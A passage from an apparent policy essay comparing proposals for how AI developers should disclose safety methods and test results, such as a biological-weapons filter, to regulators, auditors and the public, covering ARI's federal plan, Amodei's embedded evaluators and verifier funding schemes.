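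Coglianese and Crum also recognise that companies may only "go through the motions" of managing risk, so they want regulators or other outsiders to audit the companies. They argue that nobody can audit an algorithm properly without information about how the company trained it or how it works. Management-based duties would therefore require companies to disclose some of their methods, at least to the auditor. Coglianese and Crum leave open whether test results and other details should go only to regulators or also to the public.

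### Federal standards and evaluators inside the company

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thinks companies should not decide for themselves what counts as safe. Its August 2026 plan for federal legislation, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, criticises the existing state laws for making developers publish safety frameworks without guaranteeing that the frameworks are any good. Under the plan, a federal regulator would set binding minimum standards for the frameworks and raise them over time. The standards would cover five areas of risk, including biological weapons and cyberattacks.

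ARI says the government could eventually let private verifiers check whether a developer does what its framework promises, but should never delegate the decision about whether the framework is good enough. In the filter example, a private verifier could confirm that the filter ran for everyone except the 12 institutes, but only the government could decide whether the company should be allowed to exempt them.

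The plan is more specific about results than about methods. A framework would have to explain how the company tests for each risk, why those tests are sufficient, and what result would trigger a response. ARI doesn't say the framework must explain how the company built each mitigation, though examiners would inspect safety practices and could presumably ask. The plan would also protect companies from being punished solely for a truthful disclosure, which should make them more willing to report a bad score.

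Critics could object that the standards might become too rigid, because no new standard could allow a lower margin of safety than the last one. ARI would let the regulator relax a technical requirement if better science made it unnecessary, but a regulator that had mistakenly set the margin too high would find it hard to lower it. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would at least force someone to review it.

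Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts more weight on access. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation based on five principles. Two concern the speed of AI development, and three bear on disclosure: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the company. Amodei had earlier proposed giving the evaluators access like an employee's, and Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some evaluators.

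An evaluator inside the filter company could find out that engineers had switched off the filter for a large customer last Tuesday, which the regulator might otherwise learn from the next filing, or never. Evaluators can also adapt faster than legislatures. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. An evaluator could examine a new kind of filter long before legislators had heard of it.

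Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposal got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Writing about Amodei's previous essay, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow down. These concerns are a good reason not to let Anthropic write the law, but they don't show that outside testing is a bad idea, since the tests would apply to Anthropic too. They are more relevant to who should choose the evaluators. Boeing's experience suggests that people who check a company from the inside can come under pressure to keep what they know from the regulator, especially if the company pays them.

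### Combining the entries

A law doesn't have to choose one kind of entry for everybody. The most obvious compromise is to send the full method to the regulator and publish a summary. European law already comes close to this, but the AI Office has to ask for the detailed description. One way to divide the imaginary company's entries would be:

| Detail | Who sees it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks blocked; share of ordinary questions blocked | Everyone | Outsiders can compare companies, and attackers gain little |
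| Whether the training data resembled the test, and who wrote each | Everyone | Nobody can interpret the scores without it |
| Size and sources of the training data; share of traffic without the filter | Regulator | Competitors could use the data recipe, and attackers might look for the gap |
| Blocking score, topics, weak languages, exempt customers, successful attacks | Regulator's staff, on the company's premises | A leak would help attackers directly |

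Keeping the most dangerous details on each company's premises matters because a regulator that stored them all would attract thieves. But secrecy makes it hard for the public to know whether officials are doing their job. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could explain individual decisions, submit to audits, or publish guidance on how they review safety cases.

This design needs officials who can read a description of a training method and spot what is missing. For the filter, the regulator would want at least one machine-learning engineer and one biologist with security clearance, plus people to keep the files safe. A generalist could check that the company had answered every question, but might not see why it matters that the same people wrote the training data and the test.

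Alternatively, the regulator could publish a default method and let companies use others. For example, it might describe a standard way to build and test a biological weapons filter. A company that used the default could file little more than a statement saying so, because officials would already know what that meant. A company that used a different method would describe it in full and explain why it worked at least as well. This would save time, and small developers would know what to do.

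But cautious companies might all choose the default, just as aircraft makers can keep following the old rules under Part 23. Every filter would then have similar weaknesses, and a trick that got past one might get past them all. The regulator could reduce this danger by setting an expiry date for each default, or by specifying only the test and letting the company choose the filter. The second option is closer to what Schuett and colleagues recommend. A default demands the most expertise at the start, because officials have to know a method that works before any company files. Later they have to judge whether a new method is equivalent, which aviation regulators found hard even with conventional software.

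A law could also require method details only above a certain level of risk. The company would test its model with the filter switched off. It would always file its results, and would file the method too if the model gave a novice real help with a biological weapon. If a quarter of the 24 filings a year had to include the method, officials would have only six full descriptions to read.

Companies would then have a reason to stay below the threshold. American chemical firms moved their stock off-site to avoid one, and an AI developer could similarly test its model half-heartedly. Schuett and colleagues note that drawing out everything a model can do takes skill and inside knowledge, so officials might not notice the lack of effort. The regulator would need its own testers, or access to a body such as the UK AI Security Institute, to repeat some of the tests. It could also follow Coglianese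 and Crum and require more from companies with a bad record, whatever their latest scores.

An auditor could check whichever entries a company files. For the filter, the auditor could send new requests to the live service, check whether the blocking score was still 0.6, and sample the training data. This would catch a company that loosened the filter after the test, which an official could not detect by reading the entry.

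ARI's rules for private verifiers resemble the system that worked in the Gujarat trial. Developers would pay fees into a fund, from which the regulator would pay the verifiers. No verifier could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer, and verifiers would have to rotate. Eventually, if there were enough good verifiers, each developer would choose one for each area of risk and the government would assign another. If the two verifiers' findings differed markedly, there would be a review.

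Audits let a regulator employ fewer examiners, but those examiners need to know just as much, because someone has to recognise a bad audit. ARI therefore wants the government always to carry out some examinations itself in every area of risk. ARI also says that no healthy market in private verifiers exists yet, so for the first few years the government would have to do all the examining and would need to hire the biologists and engineers before the first filing arrived.
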